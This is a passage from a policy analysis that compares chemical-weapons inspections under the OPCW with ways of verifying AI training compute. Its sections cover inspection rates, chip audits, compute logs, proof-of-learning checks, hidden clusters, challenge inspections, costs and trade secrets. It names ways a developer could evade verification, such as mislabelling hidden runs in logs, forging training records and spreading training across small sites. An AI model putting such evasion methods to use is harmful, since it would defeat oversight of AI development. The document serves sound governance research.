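Even a low yearly chance of inspection accumulates. At the 2024 rate for OCPFs, 3.1%, a site has about a 27% chance of at least one visit in ten years, because its chance of avoiding a visit for all ten is 0.969^10, or 0.73. The same calculation gives about 86% at the Schedule 2 rate of 18% and more than 99% at the Schedule 1 rate of 39%.

The average interval between visits worldwide would be 32 years for an OCPF, five or six years for a Schedule 2 site and two to three years for a Schedule 1 facility. The UK National Authority reports a similar interval of two to three years for British Schedule 1 sites, and a somewhat shorter one of three to four years for Schedule 2 sites.

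OCPFs don't fit the calculation's assumptions that every site in a tier has the same chance of inspection each year and that one year's draw doesn't affect the next. At the 12% annual chance estimated for 2015, a never-inspected site in pool A would have about a 72% chance of a visit in ten years, while one that stayed in pool C would have about 7%. But as inspectors visit high-scoring sites, those sites move to pool D and the program divides the remaining sites into thirds again, so a low-scoring site can rise to pool B or A without changing anything it does.

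The annual cap on visits lowers each site's chance of inspection in countries with many plants. If a country has 1,000 sites and a limit of 20 visits a year, inspectors can reach at most 200 sites in ten years, so the average site has at most a 20% chance of a visit in that time.

Even a 27% chance of inspection may substantially deter a firm from cheating if discovery would be ruinous. Inspection at that rate is much less useful for correcting honest mistakes, since most other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) could repeat the same error for a decade before an inspector pointed it out.

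### Visiting a computing cluster

Inspectors wouldn't need to choose among large AI clusters by lottery. A cluster at the threshold in the revoked American order would need about 101,000 Nvidia H100 chips, measured at 16-bit precision, which would cost about $3 billion at $30,000 each. No government publishes a full count of such sites, but at that price there are more likely to be dozens than thousands. An inspectorate that made 200 visits a year, as the OPCW does, could visit 50 clusters four times each. Far more sites exceed the European energy rule's threshold of 500 kilowatts, or roughly 400 chips, so inspectors using that threshold would probably have to draw a sample.

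Frequent visits alone aren't enough to find out what a cluster has computed. In a year, 100,000 H100s running at a third of their maximum 16-bit speed can perform about 10^27 operations, enough to train ten models at 10^26 operations each. The chips would look the same if the operator had trained no models and used them all to answer customers' questions.

Chemical inspectors can sample a reactor for residues after production has ended. A chip keeps almost nothing from a finished job once the next one overwrites its memory, and an operator can stop a job in seconds. With five days' notice, or even 24 hours', a developer could remove every trace of a training run from the machines before inspectors arrived. Inspectors would have to rely on the developer's own records or on equipment that records activity as the chips run.

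Researchers have proposed several things for inspectors to examine, which differ greatly in how soon a government could use them.

| What inspectors examine | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | The most the site could have computed | Feasible now, given a right of entry |
| Network layout | The largest job the chips could share | Feasible now, but operators can change the layout |
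| Training and job logs | What the operator says the chips did | Logs exist, but in no common format, and operators control them |
| A repeat of part of a run | Whether a declared run took place as described | Tested on small models |
| Fingerprints of model weights stored by chips | Whether there were undeclared runs | Needs new chip features and security testing |

**Chip counts.** *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) includes data-centre inspections among ten possible methods of checking an agreement. Inspectors don't need to open every server, because they can check a random sample against the operator's list of serial numbers. A site with 100,000 chips has about 12,500 eight-chip servers. If 1% of the entries were false, a sample of 300 servers would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. This check would also help to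 resolve a mismatch between a seller's records and a buyer's declaration. It would not detect chips in a building that the buyer hasn't declared.

Training a very large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly over fast links, while answering customers' questions usually takes far fewer chips working together. Inspectors could therefore trace the cables and examine the switch settings to see how many chips can share a job. But a company that wants flexibility may wire the whole site for training even if it mostly serves customers. It could also change the switch settings after the inspectors leave.

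*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a 2024 RAND working paper by Kulp and colleagues, describes a more permanent version called a "fixed set", in which chips would communicate at high speed only with a predetermined group of other chips. Manufacturers would have to build this into new chips, so it wouldn't affect those already in data centres.

Data centres use scheduling software that records which job ran on which chips and for how long. Inspectors could use these logs for a calculation similar to the chemical mass balance. For example, a site with 80,000 chips has about 701 million chip-hours in a year. If the operator accounts for 380 million spent serving customers, 210 million on declared training and 80 million on repairs and idle time, then 31 million chip-hours, or 4.4% of the total, are unexplained. H100s running at a third of their maximum 16-bit speed for that time could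 perform about 3.7 × 10^25 operations, well above the EU's threshold for a single model.

A gap in a developer's compute logs that would look like ordinary sloppiness in a chemical plant's books could conceal the training of a model that the law covers. The developer could also close the gap by recording the hidden run as computing used to answer customers' queries. Inspectors would then need evidence from outside the logs, such as customer bills or a count of the answers the model had produced. As with the Convention's "uncertainty", the rules would have to penalise missing records, or a developer could delete them to hide a run.

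An inspector could check part of a declared training run by repeating it. During training, developers regularly save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia and colleagues, 2021) proposed that a developer keep these, along with the training data and the order in which it was used. An inspector could load one checkpoint, repeat the training from there and see whether the result matched the next checkpoint. It won't match exactly, because chips working in parallel round numbers in slightly different ways, so the inspector has to allow for small differences.

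An inspector can check a training run by repeating a small part of it. Suppose a developer divides a run of 10^26 operations into 1,000 segments and an inspector repeats 30 at random. If the developer had faked 10% of the segments, the inspector would have about a 96% chance of choosing at least one of them, but if it had faked 1%, the chance would be only about 26%. Repeating 30 segments takes 3 × 10^24 operations, or ten to eleven days on 10,000 H100s running at a third of their maximum speed. That is much longer than the 96 hours allowed at a Schedule 2 plant, so the inspector would have to collect the files and do most of the work elsewhere, or leave it running on the developer's machines under supervision.

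The tolerance also leaves some room for cheating. *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), by Fang and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the original proposal, showed how to forge such records with a fraction of the computation that earlier attacks needed. The same year, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed stronger checks in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. In one, the developer commits in advance to the random numbers that determine the order of the data, so it can't choose a convenient order afterwards. Another uses the tendency of a model to perform unusually well on text it has just seen to test whether the developer used the data it listed. The checks caught every attack then known from the earlier research, but the experiments used small language models and didn't test the checks against a developer with billions of dollars at stake.

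Even a perfect repeat of a training run covers only the run that the developer declared. Inspectors could compare that run's last checkpoint with the model that customers use, which would expose a final stage of training left out of the declared total. They still wouldn't find a second model that the developer trained on the same chips and didn't declare.

The weight fingerprints that Shavit proposed for chips could reveal undeclared training runs at a declared site. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to match each one to a declared run. Fingerprints from an undeclared model would match none. The sample could be small if the hidden run had used many chips for weeks, since most chips would then hold its fingerprints.

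This proposal is also the furthest from use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) examined security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower protection. It concluded that states could eventually combine these into a reliable system, but that many of the technologies still had to be built or tested against a determined opponent. Until then, inspectors could count the chips at a declared site fairly well, but would depend on the developer's logs to learn what those chips had done.

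## Finding sites that were never declared

Routine OPCW inspections cover only sites that governments have declared, so an omitted plant can go unnoticed until another record contradicts the declaration, an insider talks or another government complains.

The best-documented omission under the Convention is Syria's, and it concerned a state's weapons, not a company's factory.

### Syria's incomplete declaration

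Syria joined the Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It told the OPCW that it had chemical weapons at 26 locations, according to the Associated Press (2026).

In 2014 an OPCW team began checking Syria's declaration against samples and other evidence. By the end of 2024 it had raised 26 "outstanding issues" and resolved seven of them. Syria amended its declaration 20 times in response. The amendments added a weapons production facility, four research and development sites, work on six warfare agents and a substantial number of munitions, according to the OPCW's annual report.

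The team therefore learned a good deal by asking questions, but only while the Syrian government chose to answer. Syria had declared one production facility as never used. Samples and other evidence indicated that nerve agents had been made there or loaded into weapons, and in October 2020 the OPCW asked for their types and quantities. Two years later Syria had still not supplied this information, according to the OPCW's *Review of the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023). The team last held talks in Damascus in February 2021. After failing to arrange another round, it went back to exchanging letters, which had achieved less.

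After President Bashar al-Assad fled Syria on 8 December 2024, the new authorities agreed to cooperate. The OPCW then received information that more than 100 further locations might have been involved in the weapons programme, though many may turn out to be irrelevant. UN News' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* reported in January 2026 that teams had visited 19 locations, four already declared. By March the total was 20, and the OPCW thought that at least two could be declarable. Samples from one undeclared location contained a warfare agent, and those from another showed signs of nerve agents.

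In August 2025, former weapons experts told the OPCW that 75 undeclared cylinders were at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW advised the Syrian authorities to keep them there, but both sides postponed an inspection because the area wasn't safe. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that somebody had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The authorities opened an investigation.

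The largest finds came in May 2026, when inspectors discovered dozens of bombs and rockets at several undeclared locations. *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (UN News, 2026) reported that some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. *Syria begins destroying Assad era chemical weapons* (Al-Monitor, 2026) reported that Syria had also found another production facility and a chemical used to make nerve agents, and had declared two storage sites. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), a report by Syria's state news agency, said that in early November inspectors identified what they believed was equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

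The OPCW knew for more than ten years that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but it learned where much of what was missing was located only after the government fell. The case is a poor guide to how long a commercial omission would last, because Syria was hiding weapons, during a civil war, from an organisation that depended on its cooperation. A firm that forgets to report a solvent plant answers to a government that usually wants the report and can prosecute. The closer parallel in AI would be a government concealing its own training project from other states.

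### Ordinary plants missing from the lists

There is much less evidence on ordinary commercial plants. The clearest omissions are the factories that some governments exempted under their own reading of the rules. The OPCW's 2015 working group didn't estimate how many there were.

Weak laws are another likely cause. The OPCW's 2023 review warned that a state without comprehensive legislation is more likely to submit an incomplete declaration. But many states with gaps in their laws have little chemical industry, so the number of such states doesn't show how many plants went undeclared.

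Yearly totals of declared plants don't help either, because they combine newly built plants with old ones that a government had previously missed.

A government could estimate how many plants are missing from its declarations by comparing them with an independent list, such as environmental permits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has declared 200 plants. Permit records show 80 plants above the threshold, and 72 of those are among the 200. The declarations then cover 90% of the plants on the permit list. If they cover the same share of all plants above the threshold, the true total is about 222, and about 22 are missing.

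Ecologists use this method to count animals they can't see. It works less well for firms, because a company that obtains its permits probably also files its declarations. The estimate would be too low and would miss plants that hide from every authority. But it would still give a rough minimum, and the eight permit-holders that hadn't declared would be the first to contact.

### Challenge inspections

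The Convention's main remedy for a suspected undeclared site is the challenge inspection, which any member can request at any place in another member state. The requesting state can first ask the other for an explanation, which is due within ten days, but it doesn't have to. The procedure under Article IX and the treaty's verification annex then runs as follows:

1. The requesting state sends its request to the Executive Council and the Director-General, naming the site and the suspected breach.
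2. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. At least 31 of its 41 members must agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention, and neither of the two states involved can vote.
3. The Director-General gives the inspected state at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. The state can't refuse them entry.
4. Inspectors go to the edge of the site and watch the exits while they negotiate with their hosts over what they will see.
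5. The hosts must let them inside within 108 hours of landing. The inspectors then have 84 hours, unless both sides agree to more.
6. The Council considers the inspectors' report and decides whether the state broke the rules. If it finds that the request was an abuse, it considers whether the requesting state should pay some of the cost.

With the minimum notice, a state could keep inspectors out of the buildings for up to five days. An ordinary organic chemical plant gets the same amount of warning, although here inspectors would watch the gates for part of that time.

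According to the OPCW's review, no member had requested a challenge inspection by October 2022. None did so in 2024, and the Director-General's March 2026 survey of current cases doesn't mention one.

One explanation is that the threat of a challenge inspection deters violations so well that nobody needs to request one. This is hard to test because successful deterrence would leave no evidence, but deterrence clearly failed in Syria. The government kept undeclared weapons while it was a member, and OPCW investigators concluded that its forces had used chemical weapons in 2017 and 2018. Other members knew that the declaration was unreliable and still didn't request a challenge inspection.

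Political risk is a more convincing explanation. A request amounts to an accusation against another government, and the accuser may have to reveal how it got its information. If inspectors find nothing, the accused government looks innocent, even if it moved the evidence in time, and its accuser looks reckless. The missing cylinders near Aleppo show how easily evidence could be moved, and in that case the host government was cooperating.

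Members have also had alternatives to challenge inspections. In 2016 the Executive Council ordered inspections twice a year at two Syrian research centres, with access to every room. This gave inspectors much of what a challenge inspection would have, without any single government having to request one. The results were limited. In 2018 inspectors detected a chemical at one centre that could have come from the breakdown of a nerve agent, and six years later Syria still hadn't explained it adequately.

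Members have discussed the allegations about Sudan under the Council's supervision, and the OPCW has made three technical assistance visits to Ukraine at Ukraine's request. These channels work well for establishing whether somebody used a chemical weapon, but they don't get inspectors into a suspect's buildings without its consent, and the Secretariat can't send them on its own initiative.

A challenge inspection would be out of proportion for an ordinary factory. If a neighbour noticed an undeclared fertiliser plant, a letter to the National Authority would probably settle the matter. The lack of requests for challenge inspections therefore shows little about whether commercial sites are missing from the declarations, but it suggests that an AI regime couldn't rely on governments to use a similar power often.

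### How large a cluster could stay hidden

Investigators looking for undeclared computing clusters have an advantage over chemical inspectors, because a few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips and outsiders can estimate how many they have made. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to verify AI agreements, puts the total at 20.2 million chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. According to the study, records could probably account for much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unexplained.

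That million is a very loose upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. To reach it, somebody would have to collect all the missing chips in one place and power them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 Nvidia H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so a million would need about 1,300 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

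Smaller clusters are harder to find but take longer to train a large model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) rates how useful different methods would be for finding clusters of different sizes in another country. The table shows two of those ratings and the number of H100s needed to reach each threshold in 35 days, running at a third of their maximum 16-bit speed.

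| Training threshold (FLOP) | H100s needed | Power draw | Satellite and aerial images | Electricity monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 (California, New York) | 100,000 | 130 MW | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10^25 (EU) | 10,000 | 13 MW | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10^24 (proposed ban, Scher and colleagues) | 1,000 | 1.3 MW | Somewhat useful | Not useful |
| 10^23 | 100 | 0.13 MW | Not useful | Not useful |

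The ratings suggest that existing thresholds are high enough for the relevant clusters to be visible. But they are the judgement of researchers who favour such an agreement, and nobody has tested them against a government trying to hide a cluster. A developer could use fewer chips and train for longer, but 1,000 H100s at the same speed would need almost a year to reach 10^25 operations and nearly ten years to reach 10^26.

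Some proposed treaties would be much harder to police because they set such low compute thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals with thresholds as low as 10^21 operations. A single H100 could perform that many in 35 days, and satellites could not detect one chip.

**Power and heat.** Large clusters need substations and transmission lines, and they give off heat that infrared cameras can detect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* cites a 2023 estimate that only about 500 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts. Investigators could check that many sites one by one, though the number has surely grown since.

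An operator could hide a cluster inside another facility that uses a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting aluminium smelters and desalination plants to check that nobody has converted them. A government might also generate its own power away from the grid, and some naval reactors already produce enough electricity for a 100,000-chip cluster. Burying a hidden cluster's transmission lines would take a long time, and satellites could see the digging.

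Detecting clusters by their electricity use is also getting harder, because the computation chips perform per watt rises by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that continues, a cluster that matches 100,000 H100s will draw only about 32 megawatts after three years. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that concealing a cluster of that size would be difficult today, but that investigators couldn't rule it out entirely.

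### Smuggled chips, foreign clusters and small sites

Export controls give buyers a reason to avoid official sales channels, and chips bought outside those channels are the most likely to be missing from a declaration. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. The estimate is very uncertain, but even 100,000 chips would be enough for a training run of 10^26 operations in 35 days if one operator had them all in one cluster. They would be much less useful for training a large model if they were scattered among hundreds of buyers.

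Investigators looking for smuggled chips can watch the repair shops and resellers that handle them, and police can pose as buyers or sellers. Scher and colleagues expect such stings to help a government search its own territory, but not to work across borders, where they would violate another state's sovereignty.

A company can also train a model on declared chips in a country that doesn't require reports of training runs. Scher and colleagues consider a company in one country whose employee works in a second and operates chips in a third. Their draft would make each state responsible for the part of the work done on its territory. The Convention has no equivalent problem, because every plant is in some country and 193 states have agreed to declare the plants on their territory.

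*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) distinguishes a hidden cluster, which investigators have to detect, from a training run spread across several firms or countries, whose parts they have to add up. Every site in a distributed run might be visible and properly declared without any government knowing that the sites had worked on the same model.

Training across many small sites could also make the table above too optimistic. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each have as many chips as a 10,000-chip cluster, but each site draws only 1.3 megawatts, too little for electricity monitoring to pick out. How well splitting up training works depends on how much efficiency a developer loses by linking distant sites. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume that the loss will be minimal, and conclude that rules on AI development would then have to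 cover small data centres as well as large ones. If the loss is large, a regulator could concentrate on big sites, but it would need to keep checking whether the loss was still large.

A declared site can also contain undeclared equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes checking that data centres have no hidden rooms with extra chips. It also suggests asking suppliers of other specialised components about their orders, because a large cluster needs much more than chips and the suppliers' records may reveal a hidden one.

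### Reports from insiders

In Syria, former weapons experts told the OPCW about the cylinders. A hidden data centre would also involve many people, including builders, electricians, cooling engineers, equipment vendors and researchers. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as very useful for finding clusters of every size down to 16 chips. They don't say the same of satellites or electricity monitoring.

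One draft treaty would require states to ban retaliation against anyone who reports a hidden cluster in good faith, and would cancel any non-disclosure agreement that forbade such a report. Informants could report through secure channels, anonymously if they wished, and states would offer asylum to them and their families. According to the proposal, the international rules for nuclear inspections contain no explicit protection of this kind. EU whistleblower law already covers people who report breaches of the AI Act.

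These protections should work better against companies than against governments, because an engineer who reports a secret state project may risk prison or worse, not just a career. A promise of asylum helps only those who can leave the country. The Syrian experts gave their information about the cylinders only after the government they had worked for had fallen.

### Challenge inspections of data centres

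Scher and colleagues model part of their draft on the Convention's challenge inspections, with several changes.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Council's role | The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council vote to stop it | The inspection goes ahead only if the whole Council agrees |
| Deadline for access | 108 hours after the inspectors land | 24 hours after the Council calls for the inspection |
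| Choice of inspectors | The Director-General | Both the inspected and the requesting state must approve them |
| Yearly limit per country | None | 20 |

The draft is much faster, which suits computing, but its voting rule looks like a serious weakness. The Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and the article on challenge inspections doesn't stop a member from voting when its own site is under suspicion. Either country could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. The Convention avoids this by excluding the requesting and inspected states from the vote and requiring a large majority to stop an inspection. Under the draft, the two countries would also run their own intelligence efforts, which might matter more to them than inspections that the other could veto.

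Arriving quickly would help inspectors establish that a cluster exists, because an operator can't easily remove 10,000 chips within a day while foreign officials search vehicles leaving the site. To find out what the chips had computed, inspectors would still depend on logs and the other evidence available at a declared site.

Daley's main objection is that access that reassures a government about compliance also gives it intelligence about the inspected state. The same cluster may train commercial models and serve intelligence agencies, so an inspector checking for an undeclared run could learn how quickly a rival can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. Better analysis increases this risk, because a government can learn more from the same data, including data it collected years earlier. The inspected state then restricts access, which leaves more doubt about compliance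 and leads the other side to demand more access.

Engineers also cannot settle how much access is enough. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much risk to accept. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the kind that needed intrusive inspections. Opponents of an AI agreement could similarly treat every imaginable way of hiding a cluster as proof that no inspection system is good enough.

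Daley nevertheless wants a rapid challenge process, because discovering a run after the developer has trained and copied the model gives no useful warning. With 100,000 H100s, a hidden run of 10^26 operations would take about five weeks. The Convention's ten days for an explanation and up to five days before entry would fit within that time if somebody reported the run early, but a delay like the five months between the tip about the Syrian cylinders and the visit would be too long.

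## Costs to firms and governments, and protection of trade secrets

Every declaration and inspection takes working time, and an inspection also lets outsiders see how a site operates. Before the Convention took effect, American critics warned that it would cost business up to $200 million a year. The Commerce Department later estimated about $2.5 million, and far fewer sites had to report than in any forecast. Filling in forms would probably be a small expense for AI developers too, but their secrets would be harder to protect.

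### What critics and officials expected

*The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, estimated that at least 10,000 American plants made enough unlisted organic chemicals to have to report. It also estimated that there were about 1,000 Schedule 3 producers and 200 to 300 Schedule 2 plants. It expected little extra paperwork for large firms and a proportionately heavier load for small ones. One company that hosted a trial inspection spent 100 working hours and $10,000 on it. The Defense Department estimated costs of $200,000 to $500,000 for large sites doing secret defence work, but the report suggested this might be too high because firms would pay some of the preparation costs only once.

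Debate over the forecasts grew more heated as the Senate prepared to vote in April 1997. *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, estimated that the treaty would affect more than 7,700 facilities, with direct costs of up to $200 million a year and indirect costs in the billions. Sterling Chemicals told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that preparing for and completing one inspection would cost it at least $200,000 to $300,000. Dixie Chemical, a firm with about 200 employees, suggested up to $50,000.

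Ultramar Diamond Shamrock, an oil company, expected to spend up to $500,000 a year on reporting for three refineries. It thought it would have to report chemicals such as chlorine, ammonia, sulfuric acid and sodium hydroxide. None of these is a scheduled or organic chemical, so the estimate was mostly for reporting the company didn't have to do. The hearing took place two weeks before the treaty took effect, and American firms had no final rules for another two and a half years.

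The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which had tested the reporting and inspection procedures, said the benefits of the Chemical Weapons Convention far outweighed the costs. Supporters also argued that staying out would be costly, since members would restrict trade with non-members. The Congressional Record (1997) gives an industry estimate of $600 million a year in lost exports, three times the critics' highest figure for direct costs, though both figures came from advocates.

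### What declarations cost

The Commerce Department asked nine companies to test its forms. The Bureau of Export Administration (later the Bureau of Industry and Security) published the results in *Assessment of the Costs and Benefits of BXA Regulation* (1999).

| Type of site | Hours per declaration | Firms expected to report | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 10.6 | 36 | 382 |
| Schedule 2 | 11.9 | 62 | 738 |
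| Schedule 3 | 2.5 | 156 | 390 |
| OCPF | 5.3 | 1,911 | 10,128 |

Notices of Schedule 1 transfers added 18 hours, bringing the total to 11,656 hours. At $27 an hour plus 20% for overheads, that came to about $378,000. The hours are rough estimates because the OCPF figure is based on only four companies and the Schedule 3 figure on two. The bureau estimated the other two figures by multiplying the time per OCPF page by the number of pages.

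The estimate of the number of firms was the larger error. The first American declarations, in 2000, covered about 559 sites, and there were still only about 600 in 2006. If the estimate of hours per form was right, the first round took at most about 3,500 hours and cost firms roughly $114,000 in total.

Exemptions probably explain part of the difference. The bureau exempted oil refinery products and food ingredients, but it didn't know how many firms this excused from reporting and left its estimate of hours unchanged. Some firms that should have reported may also have failed to do so.

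The bureau also chose the narrowest reading of the treaty it considered reasonable. If three plants on one site make 90, 30 and 10 kg of PFIB, a toxic gas with a declaration threshold of 100 kg, the site makes 130 kg in total but declares nothing under the American rule, because no single plant exceeds the threshold. The bureau planned to calculate national totals only from firms above the thresholds, whereas Britain collects figures from small users as well. The British approach takes up some time at more firms, but gives the government a fuller record to compare with other countries' trade figures.

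The savings went mainly to firms, because the government still needed staff. The bureau planned for nine federal employees and ten contractors, at a yearly cost of about $1.1 million including equipment and printing. That is about $1,900 for each of the 559 sites, compared with about $200 for the firm. If the expected number of firms had reported, the government's cost per site would have been closer to three times the firm's.

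### What inspections cost

The Bureau of Export Administration expected 40 inspections a year. Each would take a firm about 576 working hours and cost it $54,172, including preparation and a report on the costs. The government would spend another $110,240 on its own escorts, travel and equipment.

| Yearly cost, 1999 forecast | Firms | US government |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | $0.4 million | $1.1 million |
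| Inspections | $2.2 million | $4.4 million |
| Total | $2.5 million | $5.5 million |

These averages came from trial visits to one Schedule 1 facility and one Schedule 2 site, types of site that take longer to inspect than most. The Convention allows at most 20 visits a year to a country's Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs combined. If 20 of the 40 visits had gone to those sites at half the cost, the firms' bill for inspections would have been about $1.6 million. There seems to be no public tally of what American firms have spent, so the critics' $200 million can be compared only with another forecast, one based on trials.

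The OPCW bears the inspectors' costs. Its 241 industry visits in 2015 took 3,023 inspector days, or about 12.5 days each.

| Type of site | Inspector days, 2015 | Days per visit |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 216 | 19.6 |
| Schedule 2 | 856 | 20.4 |
| Schedule 3 | 203 | 10.7 |
| OCPF | 1,748 | 10.3 |

Inspection visits have become shorter or teams smaller. From 1997 to 2015, an inspection took an average of 23.6 inspector days at a Schedule 2 site and 12.8 at an "other chemical production facility" (OCPF). Industry inspections still accounted for only 21% of all inspector days in 2015, because inspectors spent most of their time watching governments destroy weapons.

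The OPCW also saves money by sending a team to a second site before it flies home. It made 59 of these sequential inspections in 2015. Of the 17 countries that received at least four industry visits that year, 15 agreed to the practice. If each sequential inspection saved three inspectors a return journey each, the OPCW avoided 177 journeys.

The expense includes training and document processing as well as days in the field. In 2015 existing inspectors spent 2,456 days in training, almost as many as they spent on industry visits, though much of the training was for work in conflict zones and other missions. The Secretariat also processed 954 documents from member states, totalling 9,205 pages.

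In Britain, most of the work is collecting data. The National Authority deals with about 350 organisations a year, while the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero counts 172 inspections of Schedule 1, 2 and 3 sites and OCPFs since 1997, or about six a year.

### Paperwork for AI developers

Under the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, a developer would have reported four times a year on its training runs, security measures and safety test results. If each report took 100 hours of staff time at $150 an hour, a developer would spend 400 hours and $60,000 a year. That is about 75 times as many hours as the owner of an ordinary organic chemical plant spends on reporting. The twelve developers on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list would spend a total of 4,800 hours, somewhat more than the estimate above for 559 American chemical sites.

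Reporting would add very little to the cost of training a large model. Training with 10^26 operations on 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 140 days takes 84 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that is $168 million, and the reports would add about 0.04%. Even if each report took five times as long, the reports would add less than 0.2%.

The Office of Technology Assessment's concern about small firms matters less for compute reporting, because few small firms can afford enough compute to cross a threshold. It would matter if a rule covered every company that modifies somebody else's model, since a company with ten employees might have to document computation it didn't do. Developers can also keep costs down by setting up a compute log before training starts, because reconstructing one afterwards would take far longer than filling in the form.

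Each notice or summary under the lighter EU and Californian duties should take less time, but both laws also require safety measures that involve far more work than the reporting. Testing a model for dangerous abilities corresponds to the work required by plant safety rules, so its cost does not belong in a comparison with chemical declarations.

### How the Convention protects trade secrets

Dixie Chemical feared the loss of its secrets more than the cost of inspection. Ralph Johnson, its vice president for environmental affairs, told a Senate hearing that an inspector who watched one of its reactors could learn the pressures, temperatures, catalysts, ingredients and reaction time. Large producers of common chemicals had less to lose, because anyone could license their methods or look them up. Dixie made its specialty chemicals with its own methods, which nobody else could buy.

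The Convention protects trade secrets first by collecting little information. The form for an ordinary organic chemical plant has no space for product names or recipes, and gives output only as a range. A government can also review the list of OPCW inspectors and reject anyone it doesn't trust before they visit.

For more sensitive sites, the government and the OPCW negotiate a facility agreement in advance, with the company taking part. The agreement lists the areas inspectors may enter, the records they may check and where staff may take samples. It can leave out research laboratories and unrelated production units. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires an agreement for Schedule 1 facilities and for Schedule 2 sites unless the site and the OPCW agree to do without it. Other sites can choose to have one. If an American firm refuses to admit inspectors, the bureau asks a court for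 a warrant.

Managed access lets a company cover equipment, log off computers, remove unrelated papers and limit how many inspectors enter a room during a visit. The company can also offer "random selective access", in which inspectors pick one building or filing cabinet from many. The company doesn't know in advance which one they will choose, so hiding something is risky, but the inspectors see only a small part of the site. The UK National Authority advises firms to use these methods sparingly, because covering everything will arouse suspicion and prompt more questions.

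Inspectors work in a locked room that they seal whenever they leave it. Before the inspectors go home, British officials check that they have erased their computers' hard drives and are taking no documents without the company's consent. The company must agree to the confidentiality level of the report, which determines how the OPCW stores it. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act makes it a crime to disclose information obtained under the Act without authorisation, and American law also punishes unauthorised disclosure. The Commerce Department designed its database of declarations to run on a separate network, and America's 1998 Act exempts confidential business information from freedom-of-information requests.

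Chemical samples are harder to control than documents because they can contain information that nobody intended to share. Kathleen Bailey, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, told the Senate committee about American trial inspections of two chemical plants. At one, analysts could still detect a batch three weeks after production ended. At the other, they identified the product, some intermediates and the reducing agents from soil and water collected outside the buildings.

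Negotiators anticipated that chemical analysis could reveal trade secrets, so they restricted the library of compounds that inspectors' instruments can search for. An instrument can therefore check for a nerve agent without identifying every ingredient in a company's product. Analysis normally takes place on site. In Britain, samples may leave for an OPCW-approved laboratory only as a last resort and with the National Authority's agreement.

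These limits don't remove the risk. Bailey said that traces of a sample could remain in an instrument after cleaning, and that a company would have to buy and keep the exposed parts, at about $15,000 per inspection, to be sure nobody analysed them later. She also warned that a dishonest inspector could secretly collect material with a handkerchief. But inspectors rarely take samples. The Office of Technology Assessment thought inspections might add only marginally to industrial espionage, because competitors already had many other ways to steal secrets.

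There appears to be no public record of a confirmed theft of trade secrets by an OPCW inspector, although a successful theft would be hard to detect. The best-known attempt to obtain the organisation's information came from outside. In October 2018 the Dutch government announced that it had expelled four Russian military intelligence officers that April for trying to hack into the OPCW's network. The OPCW was then working on the Salisbury poisoning, so industrial secrets were probably not the target.

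The main American dispute was over provisions in the 1998 Act that would allow the United States to block a challenge inspection. According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), the provisions were meant to protect national security and commercial information. Supporters of the Convention objected that blocking such an inspection would violate one of the treaty's basic premises, and that the treaty would weaken if other countries copied the provisions. Congress had not changed them by April 2002.

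### Why AI secrets are harder to shield

A thief who copies an AI model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it, while a competitor who learns the temperature and catalyst for a chemical reaction still needs a plant, trained staff and raw materials. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B has about 72 billion parameters, which take up roughly 144 gigabytes at two bytes each. A trillion-parameter model would take up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

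Alibaba published the weights of that model, so an inspector could not steal them. Developers that sell access to their models have much more to lose, and even a company that publishes its weights may keep its training data and methods secret.

Inspecting AI training also exposes more trade secrets than inspecting chemical production. At a chemical plant with a secret catalyst, inspectors can sample what enters and leaves the reactor without sampling the mixture inside. To repeat part of a training run, an inspector needs the model weights from the start and end of that part, the data used in it and the code that processed the data. These reveal most of what the developer would want to hide. Covering the equipment doesn't help, because the inspector needs the secret information itself to check compliance.

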